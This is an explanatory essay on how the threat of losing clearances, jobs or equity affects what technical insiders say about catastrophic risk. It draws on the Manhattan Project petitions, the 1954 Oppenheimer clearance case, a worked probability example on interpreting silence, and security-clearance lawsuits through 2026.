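# How the threat of losing access affects what technical insiders say about catastrophic risk

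## What access is, and how the fear of losing it can change what experts say

A technical insider is a person whose work gives them non-public knowledge of a dangerous technology, for instance as an employee, adviser or contractor. Governments and the public rely on such people to judge catastrophic risks, such as a nuclear war, a reactor accident, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. Access means permission to see the information, systems, materials or decision-makers needed for an informed risk assessment. Most insiders have access that someone else can withdraw. A government can revoke a clearance, a company can end a job or close an account on an unreleased AI system, and an agency can give an advisory panel seat to someone else. This history, which runs from the wartime atomic laboratories to the AI companies of 2026, is about how much the prospect of losing access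 changes what insiders say about danger and whom they tell.

Suppose a reactor has a slow emergency pump, and the town council wants to know whether the reactor is safe. An engineer at the company that built the reactor has read the test results but isn't allowed to discuss them. A physicist at the local university is free to talk about the reactor, but she has never seen the results and can only guess.

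### Permissions and contracts

A security clearance is a government's revocable finding that a person may see classified information. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident submarine base, mainly because of his criminal convictions, and then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the refusal. It wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance and that officials may grant one only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Their decision is a prediction about future behaviour, and it can depend on circumstances that involve no misconduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. An agency can therefore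 end an expert's access without proving that the expert did anything wrong, as happened to J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954.

Private employers use contracts to restrict what insiders say. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) prohibits revealing specified confidential information. A nondisparagement agreement prohibits criticising a party, even with true statements or public facts. Suppose the reactor engineer writes, "The emergency pump takes ninety seconds to start, and the managers who accepted that are careless." The NDA forbids disclosing the starting time, which is confidential, and the nondisparagement agreement forbids calling the managers careless, even though that opinion reveals nothing confidential. If the company later publishes the starting time, the engineer may repeat it but still may not call the managers careless.

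Vested equity is shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. If the company is private, the employee may need its consent to sell them, so a person can resign and still have most of their wealth under their former employer's control. OpenAI exploited this dependence in its exit agreements until 2024.

Publication review is the right of an employer, whether a government or a company, to inspect a text before release and to require changes or block it. *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, a 2021 federal appeals court decision, describes how American intelligence agencies do this. Current and former employees submit what they mean to publish, and the agency removes classified material. According to the CIA's *Publications Review Board* page, every officer signs a secrecy agreement on joining, and the duty lasts for life, or for as long as the government keeps the information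 classified. The CIA correctly adds that the agreement does not require absolute silence, but when a former officer may state a conclusion and not the facts behind it, the public has to take the conclusion on trust.

### Five routes from access to silence

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for what people can do when they are unhappy with an organisation they belong to. According to Tufts University's summary of *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, they can leave (exit) or say what should change and try to persuade the others (voice). Hirschman at first assumed that voice required sacrifice and exit generally did not. In later reflections on the book, he explained that the 1970 protests over Cambodia and Kent State led him to qualify this, because speaking out is not always a burden to the person who does it. Exit, in turn, seldom comes without sacrifice for a technical insider,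 because it ends the access that made the person's voice worth hearing. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment written after the book's fiftieth anniversary, discouragingly implies that leaders are likely to respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but less likely to respond in the cases between. An expert who can resign only by giving up a clearance or a block of shares seems to be one of those cases.

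The simplest cause of silence is a legal restriction. An engineer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may be brave and quite sure of the danger, but would still breach the contract by disclosing a single confidential number.

Fear of a penalty also stops speech that the law allows. A chilling effect is lawful speech withheld because the speaker fears a penalty. Retaliation is a penalty imposed because someone raised a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of clearance. In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence revoked 37 clearances and announced it in a post on X. One belonged to Harry Hannah, a contractor with 41 years in intelligence work, who lost his job as a result. In *Purged by Tweet*, Hannah (2026) says that nobody warned him, interviewed him or ever told him what he had done. He believes the purpose was to frighten those still serving. He cannot know that,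 but he reproduces a message that is better evidence of the effect. A colleague who had seen the list, but had been given no reason for the revocation, wrote to ask what Hannah had done and wondered whether his writings had been too critical of the president.

A year later the government did give a reason when it revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden. It accused him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet that Qatar had given for use as Air Force One. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and plans to sue (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the government was protecting a secret or punishing a critic. Job security also matters. Seven former employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency allege that it fired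 them for signing an open "declaration of dissent", and that it picked them because they had fewer civil service protections (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026).

Such fears are often realistic. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67% of them (the range reflects missing information). Fear of retaliation had weighed on the whistleblower in over 40% of the cases. The usual legal remedy is the protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids retaliation, usually only if it concerns specified matters and goes to specified recipients. Even a confidential report can point to the person who made it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an employee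 who reports to an independent auditor, who then investigates the company. Managers never see the report, but they see the audit and can start to guess who prompted it.

Other insiders hold back by choice, to keep their influence. The classic account is James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, asked why officials who doubted the war had said so little, and described what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too often loses standing, so officials give way on one issue to keep their influence on the next, without anyone having to threaten them. Thomson had seen men of wealth and secure reputation keep quiet "lest their connection with power be terminated". Officials who did object settled into a comfortable role, a process he called "domestication". George Ball,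 an undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate, and his colleagues periodically asked for his objections. This let him feel that he had fought and let them feel that they had listened, but the escalation continued. Thomson also grants that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, and the same kind of reasoning keeps people in the trap.

Hirschman noticed the same reluctance to resign in protest among American officials. His chapter on exit in American life, in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), also suggests why doubts surface late. He argued that people who have sacrificed a lot to join a group have a strong motive to like it, and put off admitting any qualms. He was writing about immigrants, but an insider who has gone through a background investigation and ten years of classified work that nobody outside can read has also sacrificed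 a lot to belong.

Leaving removes some of these restraints, but a former insider's knowledge goes out of date. Companies often use frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence, internally before releasing them, so a researcher who left in the spring may never have seen the one in use by autumn. Former colleagues can then answer any warning by saying that things have changed, and the critic has no way to check. People who stay can also lose access. Thomson recalled that as an issue on Vietnam became more sensitive, senior generalists shut out the specialists more completely, until in a crisis they thought the briefing papers too sensitive for the specialists to review.

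Selection changes who is in the group. If the worried people resign or lose their posts, the organisation will sound calm even if those who remain give their honest opinion. Hirschman argued that voice weakens fatally when an organisation's most valuable members leave. Thomson wrote that the McCarthy-era purges had stripped the State Department's Far East bureau of its best China experts before the Kennedy administration took office in 1961, and that the new administration made almost no effort to bring them back. He also described how "can-do guys" later replaced the Vietnam specialists as the specialists grew more pessimistic. The purges also frightened diplomats in Saigon, who remembered what Senate committees had done to colleagues who reported frankly from China, and so wrote more cautiously about the strength of the Viet Cong.

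### What an outsider can infer from silence

The council should care whether the engineer is free to talk because people draw conclusions from silence, and the right conclusion depends on what the engineer would have said under other conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one technology in five is seriously dangerous, and that each has one insider who knows whether it is. When there is no danger, the insider raises a false alarm 5% of the time. When there is danger, a free insider speaks up 60% of the time, and an insider under threat only 10%. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 200 are dangerous and 800 are not.

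| | Free insiders | Insiders under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, insider speaks | 120 | 20 |
| Dangerous, insider silent | 80 | 180 |
| Safe, insider speaks | 40 | 40 |
| Safe, insider silent | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of danger after silence | 80/840, about 9.5% | 180/940, about 19% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 120/160, or 75% | 20/60, about 33% |

Before hearing anything, the council should estimate the probability of danger at 20%. If an insider who is free to speak stays silent, the council should lower its estimate to about 9.5%. If the insider could lose access for speaking, silence should lower it only to about 19%. A council that doesn't know about the threat will mistakenly settle on 9.5% when the right figure is twice as high.

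The mistake gets worse with more insiders. If five insiders who judge independently all stay silent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.3% if they are free to speak, but is still 16% if they are threatened. A laboratory's unanimity can therefore look like overwhelming evidence when it is close to none. The economist Glenn Loury reached a similar conclusion about political speech in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, writing that apparent consensus can lose its "epistemic meaning", its value as evidence, where candour can harm the speaker. Loury's earlier *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) describes how a group can end up taking a course that many members thought ill-conceived from the start and that none of them can now criticise.

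The probability of danger after a warning falls from 75% to 33% because the example assumes that threats don't reduce false alarms. If threats deter mistaken speakers in the same proportion as correct ones, the probability stays at 75%. Silence never raises the estimate above 20% in this example, so it would be wrong to treat a quiet laboratory as a sign of hidden danger. Silence would suggest danger only if insiders spoke less often when there was danger than when there was none, which might happen if an employer made threats only when it had something to hide.

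### Rival explanations, and how to test them

An insider may have good reason to stay quiet. Some facts would help an enemy or a terrorist build a weapon, and the public is better off if the people who know them keep them secret. In *Egan* the Supreme Court spoke of a "compelling interest" in withholding such information, and doubted that an outside body without expertise could judge who should be trusted with it. This is a strong argument for hiding a weapon's design, but a weaker one for hiding the bare judgement that a programme is dangerous, which is usually of little use to an enemy. The Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* charges that agencies' cuts are often arbitrary or unrelated to security, and sometimes depend on the author's viewpoint. The institute argued against the review system in the *Edgar* case, so it is not a neutral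 source, but its charge about viewpoint can be tested by checking whether cuts fall as heavily on an agency's admirers as on its critics, as they should if their purpose is to protect secrets.

Experts' public statements may also change because their beliefs have changed, rather than because of a threat to their access. A scientist who joins a weapons programme may learn reassuring facts, and one who leaves may read more widely and start to worry. But the two explanations can overlap. If Hirschman is right about the effects of difficult entry, access can alter what a person sincerely believes, and legal protection won't lead people to voice doubts they don't have.

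Some former insiders exaggerate. Someone a company has just dismissed may want revenge, attention, or a book contract. Beri and Baker found that at least 87% of their whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives and that money played a part in 27%, which is some evidence that grudges are not the general rule. But lists of notable whistleblowers are made up of people who succeeded and came to be admired, so they seldom include cranks with grievances. Sincere people can also overstate a danger.

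Researchers have four main ways to separate these explanations. One is to compare private records with public statements. If a diary or internal memo is gloomier than the same person's testimony that week, that suggests the person had not honestly changed their mind, though it doesn't show whether fear or proper secrecy explains the gap. Private statements have an audience too. For example, minutes of George Ball's objections would have made the administration look more open to dissent than it was.

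Researchers can compare what one person said before and after leaving. In September 1965 Thomson prepared a White House pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. In April 1968, out of government, he called the war "probably unwinnable". Leaving seems to have freed him to speak, but the war had also gone badly in between, and the evidence that he doubted it in 1965 is his own later recollection. A private record from the time would make this comparison far stronger.

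A change in the law can help test whether gagging clauses silence people, because it affects many people at once, whatever their temperament or grievances. In the *Speak Out Act* (2022), Congress barred courts from enforcing nondisclosure or nondisparagement clauses in disputes over sexual assault or harassment if the parties signed them before the dispute arose. The act leaves trade secret protection in place and does not cover warnings about dangerous technology, but it illustrates how such a test would work. If the clauses had been holding people back, complaints about sexual assault and harassment should rise after December 2022 relative to other workplace complaints, which the clauses still restrain.

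The last method is to compare institutions. Thomson thought officials resigned in protest less often in Washington than in parliamentary systems, where a minister who quits can return to the back benches and still speak with some authority. Such comparisons are rough because countries and companies differ in many ways besides their rules on speech. They are most convincing when two institutions employ similar experts on the same problem and only one can take away an expert's access.

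## Atomic scientists under secrecy, 1944 to 1954

US Army general Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He let workers know only what their own jobs required, a policy called compartmentalisation, and many did not know they were making a bomb. The scientists who did know could judge what the weapon would mean for the world, but Groves controlled whom they could tell.

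### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he writes that towards the end of 1944 it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their project, and that he asked permission to go home to Britain.

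James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on Rotblat's request to leave, and the laboratory's intelligence chief showed him a thick dossier on Rotblat. The agents who compiled it claimed that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They had invented conversations and given dates for them, so Rotblat could easily refute the charge, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, although Chadwick had given permission and the meetings were unconnected with the project, and he felt that this left him vulnerable. The intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and his colleagues were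 not told that he thought the bomb had lost its purpose.

Rotblat told this story forty years later, when he was famous as the only scientist to walk out of the project, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, citing Andrew Brown's biography on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, notes that Rotblat at first warned readers that he had left out personal elements and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". His wife and family were trapped in occupied Poland, and he had refused to take British or American nationality. According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), his papers are inconsistent with some of what he wrote. The cover story may therefore have been partly true. Rotblat is the only source for the order to keep quiet, though it fits the way Groves handled the next dissenters.

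Rotblat also wondered why other scientists who had feared a German bomb stayed on. Most often, they told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to take up the question of control in peacetime. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand on their own. He thought most of the staff had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide. By this account, fear for their careers kept some people quiet in 1944, but fewer than curiosity did.

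### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The next objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had built the first reactor. In June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck wrote a secret report against a surprise attack on Japan. They argued that such an attack would set off an arms race, and that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island instead. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, added a note that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save.

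Compton also sat on a panel of four scientists who advised the government on using the bomb. The others were Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They rejected a demonstration and wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). These four had better access than Franck's committee, and no private record suggests that they secretly agreed with it. Experts who spoke candidly to the government could still disagree. The public first read the Franck Report in May 1946, nine months after Hiroshima, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it with some passages missing.

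Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to reach President Truman directly. In the spring he had given a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes had refused to show it to Truman. In July Szilard drafted a petition asking Truman to rule out using the bomb altogether, then softened it over several drafts. In the final text, *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them.

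The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium for the bomb, until the military authorities stopped it on the grounds that a petition against using an atomic bomb implied that the project had one that worked. This argument had some force, because the weapon's existence was still secret in July 1945. But the people signing already worked inside the project, and the petition was meant for the President.

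Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, was going to collect signatures there for Szilard's petition but never did. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that Teller was ashamed of having given in. But in a July 1945 letter to Szilard, Teller wrote that Szilard's objections had not convinced him, and that having worked on the bomb by accident gave scientists no special right to decide its use. The letter suggests that Teller sincerely disagreed with Szilard, rather than giving in to pressure as he later recalled. It is imperfect evidence, though, because security officers read the mail that left Los Alamos.

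At Compton's request, the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, held a confidential poll that July, asking 150 Chicago scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15% chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. The largest group, 46%, wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender, and most of the rest preferred a demonstration without an attack. The 46% are hard to interpret, since a military demonstration might or might not mean bombing a city. But reservations clearly went well beyond the 70 people who signed the petition, and a poll that hid respondents' identities was an easy way to find that out.

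Groves had insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through his deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves kept it until August. When it reached Stimson's office, Stimson was in Europe with Truman, and an assistant filed it as "Secret", so neither Stimson nor Truman read it. After the bombing, the Army refused Szilard permission to publish it. The *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, in which he asked his colleagues to let anyone who wished go on record, bears a declassification stamp dated 3 November 1961.

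Groves then looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, and wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had passed classified information to the British. He found nothing, and Szilard's fame probably protected him. Most signers were junior and lacked that protection. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few of them worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get a clearance and others objected on moral grounds. It gives no figures, so it is unclear which reason mattered more. Either way, the weapons laboratories had fewer doubters in the late 1940s than in 1945.

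### Secret from its creation

During the war, the Army imposed secrecy by order. Congress made it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also transferred the laboratories to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the commission decided it could safely publish.

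Under the 1946 act, restricted data was secret from the moment it existed and stayed so until the commission released it. No official had to classify it first, as one would a military plan or a diplomatic cable. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". On a literal reading, a university physicist who had never seen a government document and worked out a better bomb on her own would be holding restricted data that she was not free to publish. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

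Before the commission gave anyone access, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", which were considered separately from technical competence. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors, but it kept the category of restricted data and the rule that such data is secret by default.

An insider who wanted to warn the public had to know which facts the Atomic Energy Commission had released. A scientist who had read both secret reports and newspapers would have to remember where each fact came from, and could face a criminal charge for getting it wrong. The safe course was to ask the commission first or say nothing.

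### The hydrogen bomb, in secret and in print

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American officials and scientists, including Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release energy by fusing light nuclei and might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October.

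Their report assessed the risks frankly. They gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, and all eight opposed making that effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should commit itself never to build the bomb, which they warned might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the commitment to depend on a similar Soviet pledge, though they called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". The committee also recommended declassifying enough about the bomb to allow a public statement of policy.

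Three months later Truman ordered the work to continue. The public had learned of the debate almost by chance, when Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the new bomb on television while arguing for stricter secrecy. The public did not learn what the committee had advised, and the full report remained classified until the 1970s.

The episode supports the usual case for confidential advice. None of the eight seems to have softened anything for fear of losing his seat, and some might have written more cautiously for publication. But because the advice was secret, independent physicists could not check the five-year estimate, and voters could not ask why the President had overruled his own experts. The estimate proved reasonable, although it assumed the wrong design. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, which the United States tested in November 1952. Oppenheimer dropped his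 opposition when he saw the new design, which he later called "technically sweet". This looks like an honest change of mind based on new evidence.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos and still advised the laboratory, made his objections to the hydrogen bomb public. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists called on the United States to promise not to use it first. He then wrote an article for the April issue of *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission had recently told people with access to its secrets to avoid public comment on the technical side of hydrogen weapons, even if the information was unclassified. The magazine was already printing when commission officials saw Bethe's text. They had the presses stopped and demanded cuts, and a commission officer supervised the burning of some 3,000 copies.

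The cuts removed a few technical passages about fusion. Gerard Piel, the publisher, protested that the information had already appeared in print and that enforcing the commission's policy consistently would make it impossible to teach physics. He seems to have been right about prior publication, but the commission's position had some basis. Newspapers and magazines were full of guesses about the hydrogen bomb, some right and some wrong, and a reader in Moscow could learn something from which of them a former head of theory at Los Alamos chose to repeat. This argument is stronger the more an author knows, so it leaves the best-informed experts less free than journalists to discuss public facts.

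After the cuts, the April issue still included Bethe's view that a war won with hydrogen bombs would destroy the values for which the country had fought. Readers were just slightly less able to check the physics for themselves.

### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission with a top-level clearance. In July 1953 he complained in *Foreign Affairs* that officials were hiding the state of the arms race from the public. He could not give the figures because they were secret, so he wrote of the arms race, "I must reveal its nature without revealing anything."

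In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they investigated. On 21 December Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and an old opponent of Oppenheimer, showed him a draft of the charges and let him know that he could avoid a hearing by resigning quietly. Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would imply that he agreed he was unfit to serve.

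The commission made 24 allegations, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026). Most concerned his friendships with Communists and his donations to their causes before and during the war. They also included the Chevalier affair, in which a friend had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but reported the approach late and then lied to security officers about it. This was a legitimate worry for people who had to decide whether to trust him, although the commission had known most of it when it cleared him in 1947.

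The commission's last allegation was that Oppenheimer had strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it. The government was now using confidential advice it had requested as a charge against him. Newspapers printed the charges in April 1954, so many Americans first heard about the committee's advice as evidence against its chairman.

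A board of three, headed by the university president Gordon Gray, heard the case against Oppenheimer in private from 12 April to 6 May. The Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the board's members had spent a week reading the FBI's material before the hearing. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and told the commission what he discussed with his lawyers. Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer if public matters were in other hands.

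On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members thought he was loyal, but the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about his future participation, and wrote that his lack of enthusiasm had influenced other scientists. Ward Evans, a chemist and the board's only scientist, dissented.

By the time the case reached the commissioners, the hydrogen bomb was no longer among the grounds. Nichols, by now the commission's general manager, recommended revoking Oppenheimer's clearance without relying on his opinions about weapons. On 29 June the commissioners voted four to one to follow the recommendation, citing defects of character and Oppenheimer's associations. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among them, dissented. The commissioners may have meant what they wrote about character. They may also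 have seen how bad it would look to punish an adviser for his advice. The published reasons don't show how much either consideration mattered. This is a general problem with clearance cases, because an agency with an unacceptable reason for revoking a clearance can nearly always find an acceptable one to cite.

The commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance one day before his consulting contract, and with it his need for a clearance, ran out on 30 June. It could have protected any secrets by not renewing the contract. Strauss's insistence on a formal verdict suggests that he also wanted to destroy Oppenheimer's influence.

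In June the commission also published the nearly thousand-page transcript, although Gray had told witnesses that the proceedings were confidential. The Government Printing Office sold copies, so anyone could read what scientists had said freely about their colleagues and about past secret debates.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's powers, vacated the decision. She concluded that the commission had broken its own rules and that later evidence had confirmed the process was unfair. She did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

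### Whether the case silenced other advisers

People at the time expected the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance to make other scientists more guarded. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the hearing board that scientists were saying Oppenheimer was being "pilloried because he had strong opinions". In their biography *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue that scientists understood after the hearing that they could serve the state only as experts on narrow technical questions. Bush was well placed to know what scientists were saying, but he was repeating what he had heard and trying to help a friend. The biographers' claim is harder to test because an adviser who limits himself to technical matters leaves no record of what he would otherwise have written.

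Open protest is much better documented. Several hundred scientists at Los Alamos signed a statement in Oppenheimer's defence, although the commission he was fighting controlled their clearances. Physicists' professional bodies were more cautious. The president of the American Physical Society, Hans Bethe, held a clearance himself, and the commission had already burned copies of an article he had written. Physics Today has published papers showing that the society's council drafted two statements in advance for him to sign, one for an acquittal and one for a revocation. The council issued a statement on 12 June that used much of the second. The American Institute of Physics, which published the magazine, debated whether to respond at all.

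The people who testified for Oppenheimer also kept their positions. Rabi defended him while chairing the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, and remained chair until 1956. John von Neumann, who also testified for him, became a member of the commission in 1955. Von Neumann had supported the hydrogen bomb, however, so his appointment shows that scientists could safely defend Oppenheimer's loyalty, but not that they could safely share his views. Bethe is better evidence that they could, since he kept his access without changing his opinions and later argued publicly for a ban on nuclear tests.

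Oppenheimer's critics also faced disapproval. Many physicists refused to have anything to do with Teller after he testified against Oppenheimer, and this hurt him deeply. A young university physicist may have had more to fear from colleagues for criticising Oppenheimer than from the Atomic Energy Commission for defending him.

Oppenheimer is the clearest example of someone falling silent. After he lost his clearance in June 1954, he rarely criticised nuclear policy in public again, and in 1955 he declined to sign the manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein were circulating. He no longer had access to lose, and his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton was secure, so the threat of losing access does not fully explain his silence. Public humiliation seems to have mattered more to him than the clearance did, although some of his reluctance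 may have come from disagreement with the manifesto.

The case therefore did not silence physicists in general. The protesters whose names survive were mostly eminent professors who could have lived comfortably without a clearance. Much less is known about engineers and junior staff whose entire careers depended on one, but the experience of the Szilard petition's signers gives some reason to think these workers had more cause for worry. The record shows at most that some advisers became cautious, and it is impossible to say how many.

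### How far the courts and the President can protect a clearance

Oppenheimer did not sue, and he probably would have lost if he had. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left the merits of clearance decisions to the executive branch. But Egan, the employee in that case, had received notice and a chance to reply, and the Court assumed that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could still check whether an agency had followed the required procedure. Lower courts have disagreed since then about how much they can review.

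In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviews how the federal appeals court in Washington has handled disputes over security clearances. In *Greenberg* (1993), the appeals court agreed to hear employees' objections to questions the government asked during clearance investigations, because they were challenging the method of gathering information and not a decision about a particular person. In *Rattigan* (2012), it allowed a claim that FBI employees had knowingly passed false information to the security officials who judge clearances. But it has refused to hear challenges to the clearance judgement itself. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and then fired him. Lee blamed his race, national origin and protected speech. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Katsas (2024) held that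 *Egan* barred all of these claims, including those under the First Amendment.

If courts won't examine an agency's motives for revoking a clearance, that review has to happen inside the government. In October 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. An employee can report a violation of law, an abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to a superior, an inspector general or certain other officials. An employee punished for reporting can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel can recommend restoring the clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision. Congress put similar protections into law in 2014.

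The directive gives experts a way to report their concerns, but it would not clearly have protected Oppenheimer. He gave his 1949 advice to the right people, and it concerned an enormous danger. However, that danger came from a policy the President was entitled to choose, and whistleblower rules mostly cover misconduct and hazards rather than disagreements about policy. He would have had even less protection for what he wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, because the directive does not protect warnings to the public. And if a president wants to revoke a critic's clearance, every official who could hear the critic's appeal is the president's subordinate.

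Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had held a clearance for more than twenty years, represented the intelligence officer whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance, and in March Trump did so in a memorandum that named him and others. The agencies complied without assessing Zaid individually. The Director of National Intelligence agreed in an interview that the recent revocations had been "fun".

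In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ruled that Zaid was likely to win and ordered the government not to enforce the memorandum against him. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already blocked similar measures against four law firms. Ali held that courts could examine how the government had revoked Zaid's clearance, though he did not claim the power to decide whether Zaid deserved one. The government had admitted that it skipped its normal process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali found it likely that the revocation was retaliation for Zaid's legal work and that it interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The second finding matters for technical insiders because an engineer with a classified concern needs a cleared lawyer to work out who may lawfully hear it. Officials can therefore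 discourage disclosures by revoking the lawyer's clearance, even if the engineer keeps theirs.

The government restored Zaid's access in January 2026 and appealed. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reported that the government left open the possibility of the intelligence agencies trying to revoke the clearance again. The Justice Department argued in its brief that the Constitution gives decisions about access to the executive and that judges may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) sets out the opposing argument, which the institute and several civil liberties groups supported in a brief.

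Three appeals judges heard Zaid's case in May 2026, and much of the argument was about whether a court could consider it. Judge Neomi Rao asked Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, what would happen if a president first cancelled the executive orders that set out the clearance process and then individually decided to revoke a clearance. Lowell answered that a court could still ask how the president had done it. According to Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*, Rao was unconvinced because earlier cases barred courts from reviewing the decision itself. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July.

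Her question exposes an awkward feature of the law, which is that an agency that wants to punish a critic is legally safer if it holds a hearing first, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1954. Lee had polygraph tests and an individual decision, and the courts would not hear his claim of retaliation, whereas Zaid could get into court because he had been given no process at all. Under *Greenberg*, Oppenheimer might have been able to challenge the wiretaps and the withheld files, but not the charge that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The difficulty also arises outside Washington. In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on *Egan* to uphold the dismissal of a claim by a former Homeland Security employee, who said that his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination (Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review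 Denied* (2026)).

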